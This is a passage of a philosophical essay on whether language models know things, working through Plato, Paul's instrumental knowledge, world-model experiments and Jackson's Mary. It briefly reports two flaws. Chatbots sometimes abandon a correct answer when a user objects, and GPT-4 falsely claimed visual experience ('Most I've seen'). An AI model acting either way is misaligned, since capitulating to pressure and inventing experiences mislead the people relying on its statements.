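In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two guides to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. One knows the way, while the other has never been there but has a right opinion about the way. Meno agrees that the second man is just as good a guide. He then suggests that the man with knowledge will always find the way and the other only sometimes, but Socrates replies that the second man can't go wrong as long as he keeps his right opinion. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than right opinion.

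Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move by themselves and would run away unless someone tied them up. True opinions also tend to leave, he says, until the person who holds them ties them down with "causal reasoning", by working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and stay in the person's mind.

Socrates's explanation of knowledge doesn't depend on having made the journey, although only one of the men in his example has. Someone could walk to Larissa a dozen times behind a friend, in fog, and have no idea why the road goes where it does. By that explanation, he would be further from knowledge than someone who worked out the route at home from a good map.

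A chatbot's answer about Koraku-en is tied down between conversations but not always within them. Ordinary conversation doesn't alter the weights, so the next user will also be told that the garden is in Okayama. Within a conversation, chatbots sometimes give up a correct answer because the user objects. Koraku-en makes a good test because Tokyo has a garden with nearly the same name, Koishikawa Korakuen. If a user insists that he visited Koraku-en in Tokyo last week, a model with some grasp of why its answer is right can explain that there are two gardens. A model that apologizes and agrees that the Okayama garden is in Tokyo has an opinion that isn't tied down.

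The other case comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in Harold Fowler's 1921 translation. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates objects that the work of orators in the law courts shows otherwise. They have only as long as the water-clock allows to persuade the judges about, say, a robbery. If they persuade the judges of the truth, the verdict is correct. But the judges have relied on hearsay about something that one can know only by having seen it, so they have a true opinion without knowledge.

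Myles Burnyeat noticed that Socrates gives two reasons here that seem to conflict. If the judges don't know what happened because the water-clock limits their time, they could come to know it given more time, but more time won't help if the reason is that they weren't there. In *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, Nawar (2013) proposes a way to reconcile the two. Socrates is talking about things that one can know *only* by having seen them, which suggests that one can know other things in other ways, just as saying that certain illnesses need a doctor implies that the rest don't.

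People can surely know where a garden is without having seen it. A garden stays where it is, so anyone who doubts the guidebook can check a map or a railway timetable, whereas a robbery may leave no trace except in the memories of the people who were there. Plato's example of the jury therefore gives us no reason to think that someone must visit Koraku-en to know its location.

Nawar reads the passage as setting a different requirement, that a person knows something only if she gets it right through a capacity of her own. This may be harder for a model to meet. The judges are passive, since a skilled speaker produces their opinion, and they are right because of his ability rather than theirs. A pupil with a good teacher still has to see the answer for herself. In the first stage of training, a model is at least as passive as the judges. An assistant that finds two web pages placing Koraku-en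 in different cities, and works out that they describe different gardens, is doing something more like learning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, Plato's subject is what he calls *epistēmē* rather than knowledge in general, so he probably wasn't asking about the everyday notion. The dialogue ends without a definition of *epistēmē*. Burnyeat took it to require understanding, including a suitable explanation. By that standard, few tourists visiting Koraku-en know where it is.

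### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Paul starts from a less demanding idea of knowledge as information together with the capacity to use it to guide action. Plato's second guide would have knowledge in this sense. Paul then finds a counterpart in the chatbot for each part of the traditional analysis. The statement about Okayama is true. The chatbot has what she calls an instrumental belief, since it holds the information and uses it, for example to answer a question or plan a trip, and reliability takes the place of justification. On her account, the chatbot therefore knows, in an instrumental way, that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and it doesn't have to feel sure of anything.

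A thermostat also holds information and acts on it, but Paul doesn't want to count it as a knower. An earlier definition in *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) suggests a way to exclude it, by tying instrumental knowledge to success on an appropriately wide range of tasks. A thermostat that registers 17 degrees can use that information only to switch on the boiler. A chatbot can use the fact about Okayama to correct a photo caption, choose an airport or answer a question in Portuguese.

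That deals with the thermostat, but a car's navigation system is a harder case. It stores the garden's position and guides drivers there from thousands of starting points with few mistakes. Range is a matter of degree, so on this account either navigation systems have a little instrumental knowledge or somebody has to choose a cut-off.

Yildirim and Paul also suggest how a model acquires its range of abilities. A model can predict the next word better if it works out what kind of task the text involves, which they call inferring the task structure. For instance, a summary usually follows the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They think a model can infer the task structure while knowing very little about the world. A translation program might learn how French phrases correspond to English ones without understanding the things they describe.

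They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which people have when they use a world model to grasp what a sentence is about. A world model, in their sense, is an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of what it represents, as a good simulation of falling objects does. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. The change of wording would make little difference to someone who pictures the objects.

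In the 2026 article, Paul describes worldly knowledge as coming from causal contact with the world. Contact and a good world model usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose someone leads a blindfolded man through Koraku-en. He has been in contact with the garden, but he couldn't draw a plan of it. A historian in Leeds who has studied the plans could tell him which bridge he crossed, although she has never been to Japan. If contact is what matters, he is better placed than she is, even though she could better answer almost any question a visitor might have.

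Paul proposes to revise the concept of knowledge so that instrumental knowledge counts. She doesn't claim that the existing concept already covers the chatbot. Much of the motivation comes from her earlier paper with Yildirim, where they describe a "Kuhnian moment", after Thomas Kuhn, who argued that sciences sometimes have to replace their basic concepts. In the old vocabulary, a language model either knows things as people do or merely follows the patterns of a language. A third category would fit better, because the sphere and the cube count against the first description, and the second seems too weak for a system that can summarize, translate and pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window.

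One reason to call the third category "knowledge" is that people use the word to decide whom to ask, and a chatbot is worth asking where Japanese gardens are. But the word also leads us to expect more than a single right answer. If a colleague knows that balls balance better on boxes than boxes do on balls, we expect her to be right about spheres too. We could no longer expect that under the revised concept, and would have to find out separately how far each piece of knowledge extends. The adjective "instrumental" is a warning about this, but people tend to drop adjectives like that. The revision would also only give the two sides different words for their positions, without refuting anyone who denies that the model knows in the old sense.

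### Whether the model is the map or the traveller

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, replied to the paper by Yildirim and Paul. They object to treating language models as agents and deny that the ability to predict could ever amount to causal understanding. They wrote before Paul's 2026 article, but most of what they say applies to it.

"The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus is no good at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools themselves have none. In their view, a language model is the same sort of tool. We use it for our tasks, but it has none of its own and, strictly speaking, doesn't do anything. They also dislike the term "instrumental knowledge" because psychologists already use it for an animal's knowledge that its own actions bring about certain outcomes. A rat that has learned to press a lever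 for food has this kind of knowledge, but guessing the next word is not an example of it.

The comparison with a map suits the weights quite well, but it suits a complete assistant less well. Someone who wants to get to Koraku-en with a paper map has to find the garden, find the station and choose a route between them. An assistant connected to a map service can do this itself, and can also discover that the trams aren't running and look for a bus. The service then acts as the map, and the assistant as the person reading it. So the assistant uses an instrument, at least in the sense that it selects and interprets what the instrument provides, although it was the user who wanted to see the garden.

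But serving someone else's purposes doesn't seem to rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human ends, and most of us would still say that a guide dog knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog is a living animal with needs of its own, and they do stress that people learn as biological organisms pursuing what they need and want. That is a serious position, but it makes being alive the important difference, rather than being a tool, since the dog is in some respects a tool too. They would then have to explain why something must be alive to know where a garden is.

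Their second objection offers part of an explanation. If you watch coloured lights on a wall repeatedly go from green to yellow to red, you can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces the pattern, or what would make it stop. Goddu and colleagues cite evidence from developmental psychology that children come to understand causes through goal-directed action, their own and other people's. They conclude that no amount of predicting from observations can provide the idea of *making* something happen.

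They are right that an observer can't tell from the sequence of lights whether a timer or an engineer with a switch is producing it, since both could produce exactly the same one. But much of the text that models train on comes from people who intervened, for example by pulling out the plug or repairing the timer, and then wrote down what happened. A reader of their reports can learn what would change the sequence without touching anything herself. She already understands causes from her own life, so her case doesn't show that a model could learn the same thing, but it does show that text contains more about causes than a record of what usually follows what.

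When developers run the programs an assistant writes and use the scores to train it, its weights change because of the results of its own output. This resembles a rat learning to press a lever for food, the kind of learning that Goddu and colleagues contrast with prediction, although the model has no hunger to satisfy.

Knowing that Koraku-en is in Okayama takes very little causal understanding. Someone can know which city the garden is in without knowing who built it or why. The objection about causes is stronger against the claim that a model knows how balls and boxes behave.

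### Knowing about Japan by hearsay

People rarely learn where a distant garden is by going there. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, point out that our knowledge goes far beyond our own experience largely because of language. If a woman in Leeds reads in a guidebook that Koraku-en is in Okayama, she knows where the garden is. Epistemologists call this learning from testimony, meaning from what someone else says or writes.

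Somebody saw the garden, somebody wrote about it, and she read what they wrote. A similar chain leads from the garden, through guidebooks, to a model's weights. If such a chain counts as causal contact, the model has it too. If it doesn't, neither the woman nor almost anyone else outside Japan has worldly knowledge of where Koraku-en is. The same problem arises for Piccinini and Hetherington, who require a knower to ground her representation in the fact itself and not only to act on it. They need to explain how other people's words can ground a representation of a faraway fact, and it isn't obvious that their explanation would exclude the model.

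Unlike the model, the woman has at least walked in other gardens and caught trains. The sentence conveys something different to her because she has seen and smelled gardens. She is also better able to act on it, since she would recognize a garden when she got there, and she is a better judge of sources because she has met people who bluffed when they gave directions. But her experience gives her no extra evidence about Koraku-en, since nothing she has seen in Yorkshire makes Okayama a more likely answer than Hiroshima.

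Philosophers disagree about how carefully a hearer has to judge what people say. David Hume thought we need reasons from past experience to trust what people tell us. Thomas Reid thought we may trust them unless we have a reason not to. The model seems to fail Hume's requirement, because it has never compared a guidebook with a garden and can only compare texts with other texts. But the woman has never compared this guidebook with this garden either, and many of her reasons for trusting books about Japan come from other things she has read or heard.

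Reid's view is more generous to hearers, but it still assumes that someone is telling them something and that they take it that way. Nothing like this happens in the first stage of training. A model does have to distinguish guidebooks from fantasy novels to predict them well, because different sentences tend to follow in each, so it may end up treating guidebooks as a guide to the real world. Even then, it would be strange to say that the guidebook's author *told* the model where the garden is, because the process is more like picking up an accent than believing what someone says.

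Text in the context window is a better candidate for testimony. Suppose an assistant searches the web and opens a page from Okayama's tourist office. The page contains a definite claim from an identifiable source, and the assistant can compare it with other pages before relying on it. The assistant is then in roughly the same position as Plato's judges, who heard about an event from speakers but hadn't seen it themselves. Anyone who thinks modern jurors can know that a defendant is guilty has a reason to accept that an assistant can learn from such a page, unless they have another reason to exclude the assistant.

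The woman in Leeds can also connect the fact to other facts. If a travel agent sends her an itinerary that has her leaving Koraku-en at noon and reaching Sapporo by tram at half past, she will notice the mistake, because she thinks of Japan as a space in which some places are far apart. Someone could argue that this is the real benefit of having perceived other things, and that a model trained on text can't have it. Whether it can depends on what such models represent internally, which researchers have tested.

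### What the evidence on world models supports

Paul assumes that language models lack both world models and full linguistic competence, but the two assumptions are not fully independent. Yildirim and Paul follow Kyle Mahowald and colleagues in separating formal competence, which is command of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which includes knowledge of the things people use language to talk about. In 2023, they took it for granted that models had formal competence. If full competence includes functional competence, then a model that knows nothing about the world lacks full competence by definition. So most of the argument depends on whether language models have world models.

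The best-known evidence that models can have them comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they surround. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the experiments in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million sequences of random legal moves, written as strings such as "E3, D3, C5" with no mention of a board or rules. The trained model almost always produced a legal next move.

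The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes did badly. More powerful probes reached about 98% accuracy, but a powerful probe may compute the position from traces of the move list, in which case its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues solved this by changing the labels. When they trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player who had just moved, accuracy rose to 99.5%. They also altered the model's internal record of the board and found that its moves changed to match, which shows that Othello-GPT uses the record to choose moves.

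The experiment shows that a representation of the board causes the model's moves, but not that the model has any concept of causation, so it still isn't quite what Goddu and colleagues were asking for. It does show that training on sequences alone can give a model an internal state that matches a situation it has never perceived, which one might have expected to be impossible.

In 2024, a group of student researchers reported that the network's record of the board was made up of many separate rules. One unit, for example, seemed to apply the rule that if A4 was just played while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now count as "yours". Rules like this are sometimes wrong and sometimes conflict, but a large number of them together nearly always give the right position. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well by adding more and more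 epicycles. A person who understands Othello could play it on a ten-by-ten board, but a collection of rules about particular squares would not help with that. The students' report had not been peer reviewed when Mitchell wrote about it, and she treats it as a conjecture.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of Manhattan, closer to Plato's example of the road, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them as lists of turns, and trained models to predict the next turn. The street network had 4,580 intersections. The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their internal states also seemed to record where the taxi was.

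Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, however, and Vafa and colleagues show why with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it has a legal move to offer in more than 99% of positions. So they used a stricter standard. Let q be a situation in the real world, such as being at a certain corner on the way to a certain address, and let s be any list of turns that leads to q. A model has recovered the world if, for every such q and s,

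L_world(q) = L_model(s)

Here L_world(q) is the set of continuations the streets allow from q, and L_model(s) is the set of continuations the model treats as possible after s.

Two tests follow from this. If two taxis bound for the same address reach the same corner by different streets, the model should allow both the same continuations. If they are in different situations, it should allow at least one of them a continuation that it rules out for the other. The random program in the disc game passes the first test and fails the second completely. The taxi models did badly on the new measures. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' answers implied, it looked very little like Manhattan, with streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the models' route planning broke down.

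In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a right opinion about the road guides as well as a man who knows it. The taxi models also gave very good directions until a street was closed. Socrates's comparison leaves out what happens when the usual road is blocked. A man who had walked around Larissa or studied a good map could find another way, unlike a man who had only memorized the turns. This ability to recover from a surprise is at least part of what makes knowledge more useful than a correct opinion.

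Some of the same researchers later found a similar result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three co-authors trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. The model predicted orbits well, but it failed to apply Newton's laws when the researchers adapted it to other physics problems.

All of these models were small, and each had trained on a single kind of sequence. A chatbot trains on atlases and timetables as well as directions, and there is some evidence that this gives it a rough map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. The probes could locate places approximately, including places left out of the probes' training data. This doesn't establish that a model uses these coordinates when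 it plans a trip.

Mitchell concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models, and she thinks that people probably also rely on a mixture of world models and rules of thumb. People's mental maps have faults too. Many Americans would put Reno east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. They still know where many places are, so a distorted map is not enough to rule out knowledge.

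Paul's assumption is therefore too sweeping if it means that language models have nothing like a world model. It is more plausible if it means that what they have is patchy and likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, though the experiments don't show how patchy it is in the assistants of 2026. None of this matters much for knowing the single fact that Koraku-en is in Okayama. The woman in Leeds knows that from one line in a guidebook, and she would still know it if her idea of Japanese geography were badly wrong. The quality of the world model matters more for the larger claim that a chatbot knows its way around Okayama. To test that claim, a researcher could invent a plausible city with its own streets and bridges, describe it to the chatbot in words, and ask for a route to the garden after closing the nearest bridge.

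## Knowledge of colour without sight

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. The woman in Leeds had seen other gardens, though not Koraku-en, whereas Mary has never seen any colour. She has learned every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or a blue sky, from the light that reaches the eye to the movements of the throat when someone says "blue". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

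Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reduces his argument to two premises. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision, but she lacks some information about it. So not all information is physical. Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, but most people still share his intuition about Mary. In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

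A language model trained only on text is in a similar position to Mary, having read a great deal about red without seeing any. But Mary has advantages that the model lacks. Jackson stipulates that her information is complete, while a model has only what training left in its weights. Mary can also see shapes and shades of grey, and she can hear, touch and taste, so when she reads that red is a warm colour, she knows what warmth feels like.

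Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. If someone tried to trick her by handing her a blue banana as she left, he thinks she would know enough about her own reactions to blue light to notice that it was the wrong colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that she could scan her own brain and find the activity that blue things cause in other people. But if she then thinks "so this is blue", she seems to have learned something, even though she needed her old knowledge to learn it.

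Most physicalists accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a non-physical fact. They disagree about what it is, and so about what a text-only model would be missing.

### Abilities

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains know-how. For Lewis, knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it. On this view, Mary learns no new truth when she sees red, just as a child can learn to whistle without learning any new truth about whistling.

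A text-only model has no experience of red to remember, and it can't recognize one because it receives only text. Its ability to produce a colour doesn't show that it can imagine one. A model asked to write a web page with a tomato on it can supply the code #FF6347, which produces the shade web designers call "tomato". But Mary could have looked up the same code in her room, so producing a colour can't be the ability she was missing.

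On Lewis's account, the model lacks a skill rather than information. The skill he meant is recognizing experiences, which a system can do only if it has them. Connecting a camera would not be enough, because a machine that sorts red tomatoes from green ones is recognizing tomatoes, and few people would say it knows what red is like.

Critics have also raised cases that seem to show that being able to imagine a colour is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what it is like to see it. Earl Conee and Torin Alter describe someone who can't picture colours at all, but who surely knows what green is like while she stares at a green wall. Conee's other example is Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at picturing the shade halfway between two others. Once she learns that cherry red lies between burgundy and fire red, both of which she has seen, she is able to imagine it,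 but she doesn't know what it is like until she actually imagines it.

### Acquaintance

Conee argued in 1994 that Mary's new knowledge is acquaintance with red, which requires experiencing the colour. She may already have known everything *about* red, including when people see it, without knowing red.

Pitt takes the extreme position in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* that someone eating sea urchin knows what it tastes like simply because she is tasting it. She doesn't have to think anything about the taste, know that she is eating sea urchin, or even have the concept of a sea urchin. On this view, a person could have the knowledge and have nothing to say, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to test it with questions. A text-only model, by contrast, can say a lot about sea urchin without ever having tasted it.

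Acquaintance, in Conee's sense, might not be knowledge at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers sometimes use "acquaintance" for a kind of knowledge and sometimes just for having an experience. If Conee means the second, he is saying only that Mary has a new experience when she sees red, which nobody denied.

Grzankowski and Tye (2019), in *What acquaintance teaches*, try to answer this worry while keeping what is right about the idea. They agree that people can know an object rather than a truth. Such knowledge is similar to love, in that it makes no sense to ask whether John's love for Bill is true or accurate. How much contact it takes to know an object depends on the object. A month in Trafalgar Square isn't enough to know London, but a whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell. Someone who then learns more truths about the smell doesn't know it any better.

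But they deny that acquaintance by itself is knowing what something is *like*. Mary must also know an answer to the question "What is it like to see red?", and her acquaintance with red must be her reason for the answer. In their example, Mary sees red while a machine records her brain activity, and she thinks "Experiencing red is incredible". Researchers then make her forget the episode and fit her with lenses that block colour. She later watches the recording, believing that it shows a friend, and hears the person on the screen call the experience amazing, which she believes. She again knows a true answer to the question and can express it in the same words, but she no longer knows what red is like, because her answer now rests on someone else's word instead of her own experience.

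This describes a text-only model rather well. Its sentences about red may be true and even insightful, but they come from what other people wrote. If it knows those truths, it knows them as Mary does when she watches the recording.

In a footnote, Grzankowski and Tye allow that testimony is sometimes enough for knowing what an experience is like. A nervous man is about to see red for the first time, and his friends have told him that it will be like a frightening hallucination. When he asks what it will be like, Mary, who hasn't seen red either, tells him that it is a lot like seeing orange. A colleague might naturally say that Mary knows what it is like, and that now the man does too. A text-only model could have given him the same answer. So "the model knows what red is like" might be true when someone wants reassurance, but false in a seminar on Jackson.

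### An old fact under a new concept

The most popular physicalist reply compares Mary to someone who knows that the morning star is a planet and later learns that the evening star is a planet. Both are Venus, so that person has learned a second way of knowing the same fact. In the same way, seeing red gives Mary a new concept of an experience that she could previously describe only in terms of physics and physiology. Defenders call this a phenomenal concept, which nobody can have without having had the experience. On this view, a text-only model would lack one way of thinking about red but might still be able to know every fact about it.

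Derek Ball and Michael Tye reply that there are no such concepts, because people can borrow a concept from other speakers. In an example from Tyler Burge, a patient complains of arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and when the doctor tells him so, he accepts the correction. He already had the concept of arthritis, though he partly misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, Mary has the concept of red before her release, because she talks about red paint with her colleagues and defers to them about which tins contain it.

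A language model can borrow concepts in this way if it uses the word "red" as a member of the community of speakers, but not if it only reproduces how they use it. If it can borrow them, it can think about red as fully as Mary can in her room. Alter answers Ball and Tye by distinguishing having a concept from mastering it, and he thinks Mary masters the concept of red only when she sees the colour. On Alter's view, the model would have only a borrowed concept of red, much as most of us have a borrowed concept of a quark.

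These three replies differ on what Mary gains, but none of them challenges her earlier factual knowledge. Jackson's original argument doesn't either, since it assumes that she knows all the physical facts. Mary's case therefore doesn't support the view that a system must have seen a tomato to know that tomatoes reflect mostly red light. It does support the many-kinds reading of the nurse's five parts, because it seems to separate knowledge of facts from acquaintance. But Mary is fictional, and Jackson stipulated what she knows. People born blind are better evidence of what someone can learn about colour without seeing it.

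### What adults born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He reasoned that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" referred to their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people born blind know about what animals look like. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 sighted people online. Participants read the names of animals on cards, in Braille or in print. Among other tasks, they sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

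For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of blind participants and the share of sighted participants who had put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' results, so that 1 would mean both groups ranked all the pairs alike. They also asked sighted participants to describe their piles, and measured how brief and uniform the descriptions were. A higher score in the last column means that a feature was easier to put into words.

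| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. The researchers conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that swans are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they are white.

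Individual answers fit this explanation. Nearly all participants in both groups said that pigeons have feathers. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, a sensible guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape from the others, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

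Blind participants, using the same kind of inference, were right about sharks more often than sighted participants. Of the blind group, 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted group, most of whom said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. The researchers mostly scored participants by their agreement with sighted people, which is a reasonable measure of shared knowledge but not of accuracy. How much sighted people rely on appearance also depends partly on how they live. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, a later study from Bedny's group, cites evidence that experts, and people who live closer to nature, pay more attention to behaviour and ecology when they compare animals.

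Another possible reason for the low agreement about colour is that people rarely mention some features that are easy to describe, such as that crows are black. Kim and colleagues considered this but knew of no evidence for it. In a reply in the same journal, *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) examined how much sighted people's language could teach anyone about typical animal colours, and concluded that it does not help blind people learn them.

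### Why two stop signs match

Knowing which colour goes with which animal is only a small part of understanding colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked participants what colour things are and how likely two things of the same type are to be the same colour. The things included natural ones, such as lemons, artefacts whose colour matters to their function, such as stop signs, and artefacts whose colour doesn't, such as cars. A conference abstract on the work, *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, lists 20 blind and 20 sighted adults as participants.

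Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, whereas all of the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars. The pattern held even for objects the researchers had made up, so participants can't have been repeating something they had heard. Blind participants also gave detailed and coherent explanations of why things have the colours they do.

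This is almost the reverse of what Locke expected. He imagined a blind person who could repeat "marigolds are yellow" without understanding it. Many participants in this study didn't know the colour of a banana, but they understood what it means for bananas to have a typical colour and cars not to. A friend could supply the missing fact in one sentence, so not knowing it is weak evidence of how well a person understands colour.

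Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked a similar question in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Having many colours helps half of these objects serve their purpose (a book of fairy tales, for example) but not the other half (such as an instruction manual).

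Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colourful. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 on average with those of either group. For the difference within each matched pair, such as the fairy-tale book and the manual, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23).

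GPT-4 and blind people cannot be assumed to know about colour in the same way. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, the kind of arbitrary fact that blind participants often hadn't learned. They leave open whether GPT-4 also has a theory of why objects have the colours they do, or has only read enough to imitate someone who has one. Blind people have also perceived coloured objects through their other senses, by holding books, peeling bananas and travelling in cars, which a text-only model cannot do.

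The participants also explained their answers. A sighted person based her answer about instruction manuals on experience. A blind person gave a reason that didn't depend on having seen one, which was that a manual would need a colour that made it easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The rest of its answer described a manual well, but it had claimed visual experience it didn't have. On Grzankowski and Tye's account, such experience is what separates knowing what red is like from knowing truths about it.

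### Ratings of flowers, before and after pictures

In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models and people on a much larger set of words. They used existing human ratings of 4,442 English words. People had rated, for example, how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, how much they experience what the word refers to by seeing, hearing or smelling it, and how much they experience it by using parts of the body such as the hands or mouth. Xu and colleagues gave similar instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

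The models' ratings resembled people's most closely for features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as pleasantness. The resemblance was weaker for sensory features and weakest for motor ones. Models with visual training did better on features related to vision. This suggests that a model without sensory contact misses some information, as well as any experience it might otherwise have had. For example, people seem not to have written down enough for a model to learn fully how much smell matters to their idea of a flower.

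The improvement with pictures is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 and Gemini differed from their predecessors in more ways than visual training, and some of the gain may have come from those other differences. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues had models judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds, tastes and other stimuli are. GPT-3's and GPT-4's judgements both correlated with people's, and the researchers could recover the colour wheel from the models' judgements. But GPT-4's visual training brought no improvement specific to vision, and it made little difference whether GPT-4 saw the colours or only read descriptions of them.

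Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and Marjieh count GPT-4 among the models trained on images as well. A version that accepts only text may still have learned from images, and OpenAI has not published enough about the training to settle the question. This uncertainty weakens any conclusion from Hauptman's results about what can be learned from language alone.

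### A camera and a blue banana

Most leading assistants now accept pictures. Typically, software divides a picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words. Pictures can reach a model during training or in use, with different effects. A photograph of a tomato in the training data leaves information in the weights, just as a sentence about tomatoes does. A photograph in the context window connects the model to a particular tomato. If that tomato were green, the numbers would be different, and the model's answer about its colour should be different too.

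That is presence of a kind, because the state of the thing now affects what the model says about it. But a model can receive a picture and still answer from memory. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Leading models asked to count averaged about 17% accuracy, often giving the number that was right for the normal version. Newer models may well count better, but the test remains a good one, and Dennett's blue banana would work in the same way. A model that is given the photograph and reports a yellow banana isn't using its camera to find out about the banana.

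If the model says "blue", it now has more than information about bananas in general, and it can correct its expectations by looking. On Pitt's view, it is acquainted with blue only if it has a conscious experience of blue, which a camera doesn't guarantee any more than a light meter does. The model receives only numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, which Mary could have read from a printout in her room, but that doesn't rule out such an experience. The nerve signals that leave a human eye aren't blue either, and people still see blue. Acquaintance depends on what the system does with its input and whether doing it involves any experience, which we can't learn by counting correct answers.

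For most practical purposes, being able to examine a particular object matters more than having the experience of seeing colour. A cook can learn from a text-only model that ripe tomatoes are usually red. She can also use a model with a camera to check whether the tomato in her hand looks ripe. A blind cook can check by pressing the tomato and smelling the stalk, and will sometimes find that a fully red tomato is still hard.

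## The amnesiac in the library who cannot tell where he is

A camera can show a model which tomato is on the table, but not whose kitchen the table is in or what day it is. The nurse knows such things about her own situation without thinking about them. In *Frege on Demonstratives*, John Perry (1977) described Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the main library at Stanford University. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and he believes all of it. But he still doesn't know who or where he is until he can say that *this* is aisle five on the sixth floor and that *he* is Rudolf Lingens.

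Another book wouldn't help by itself, because whatever it contains is just as true for the librarian at the desk. Perry uses David Hume as an example. If Hume knew he was Hume simply by believing truths that are open to anyone, then anyone else could know himself to be Hume by believing the same truths. Perry also invents a madman called Heimson, who thinks he is Hume. Both men say to themselves "I wrote the *Treatise*", and their inner lives at that moment may be very similar, but only Hume is right.

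### Perry's answer and Lewis's two gods

Lingens lacks what Perry calls self-locating knowledge. Perry explains it by distinguishing the information someone has from the way he has it. Words such as "I", "here" and "today" each have a rule that determines what they refer to on a given occasion. "Today", for example, refers to the day on which the speaker says it. Hume and Heimson follow the same rule for "I", but the word refers to a different man in each case, so Hume's belief is true and Heimson's is false.

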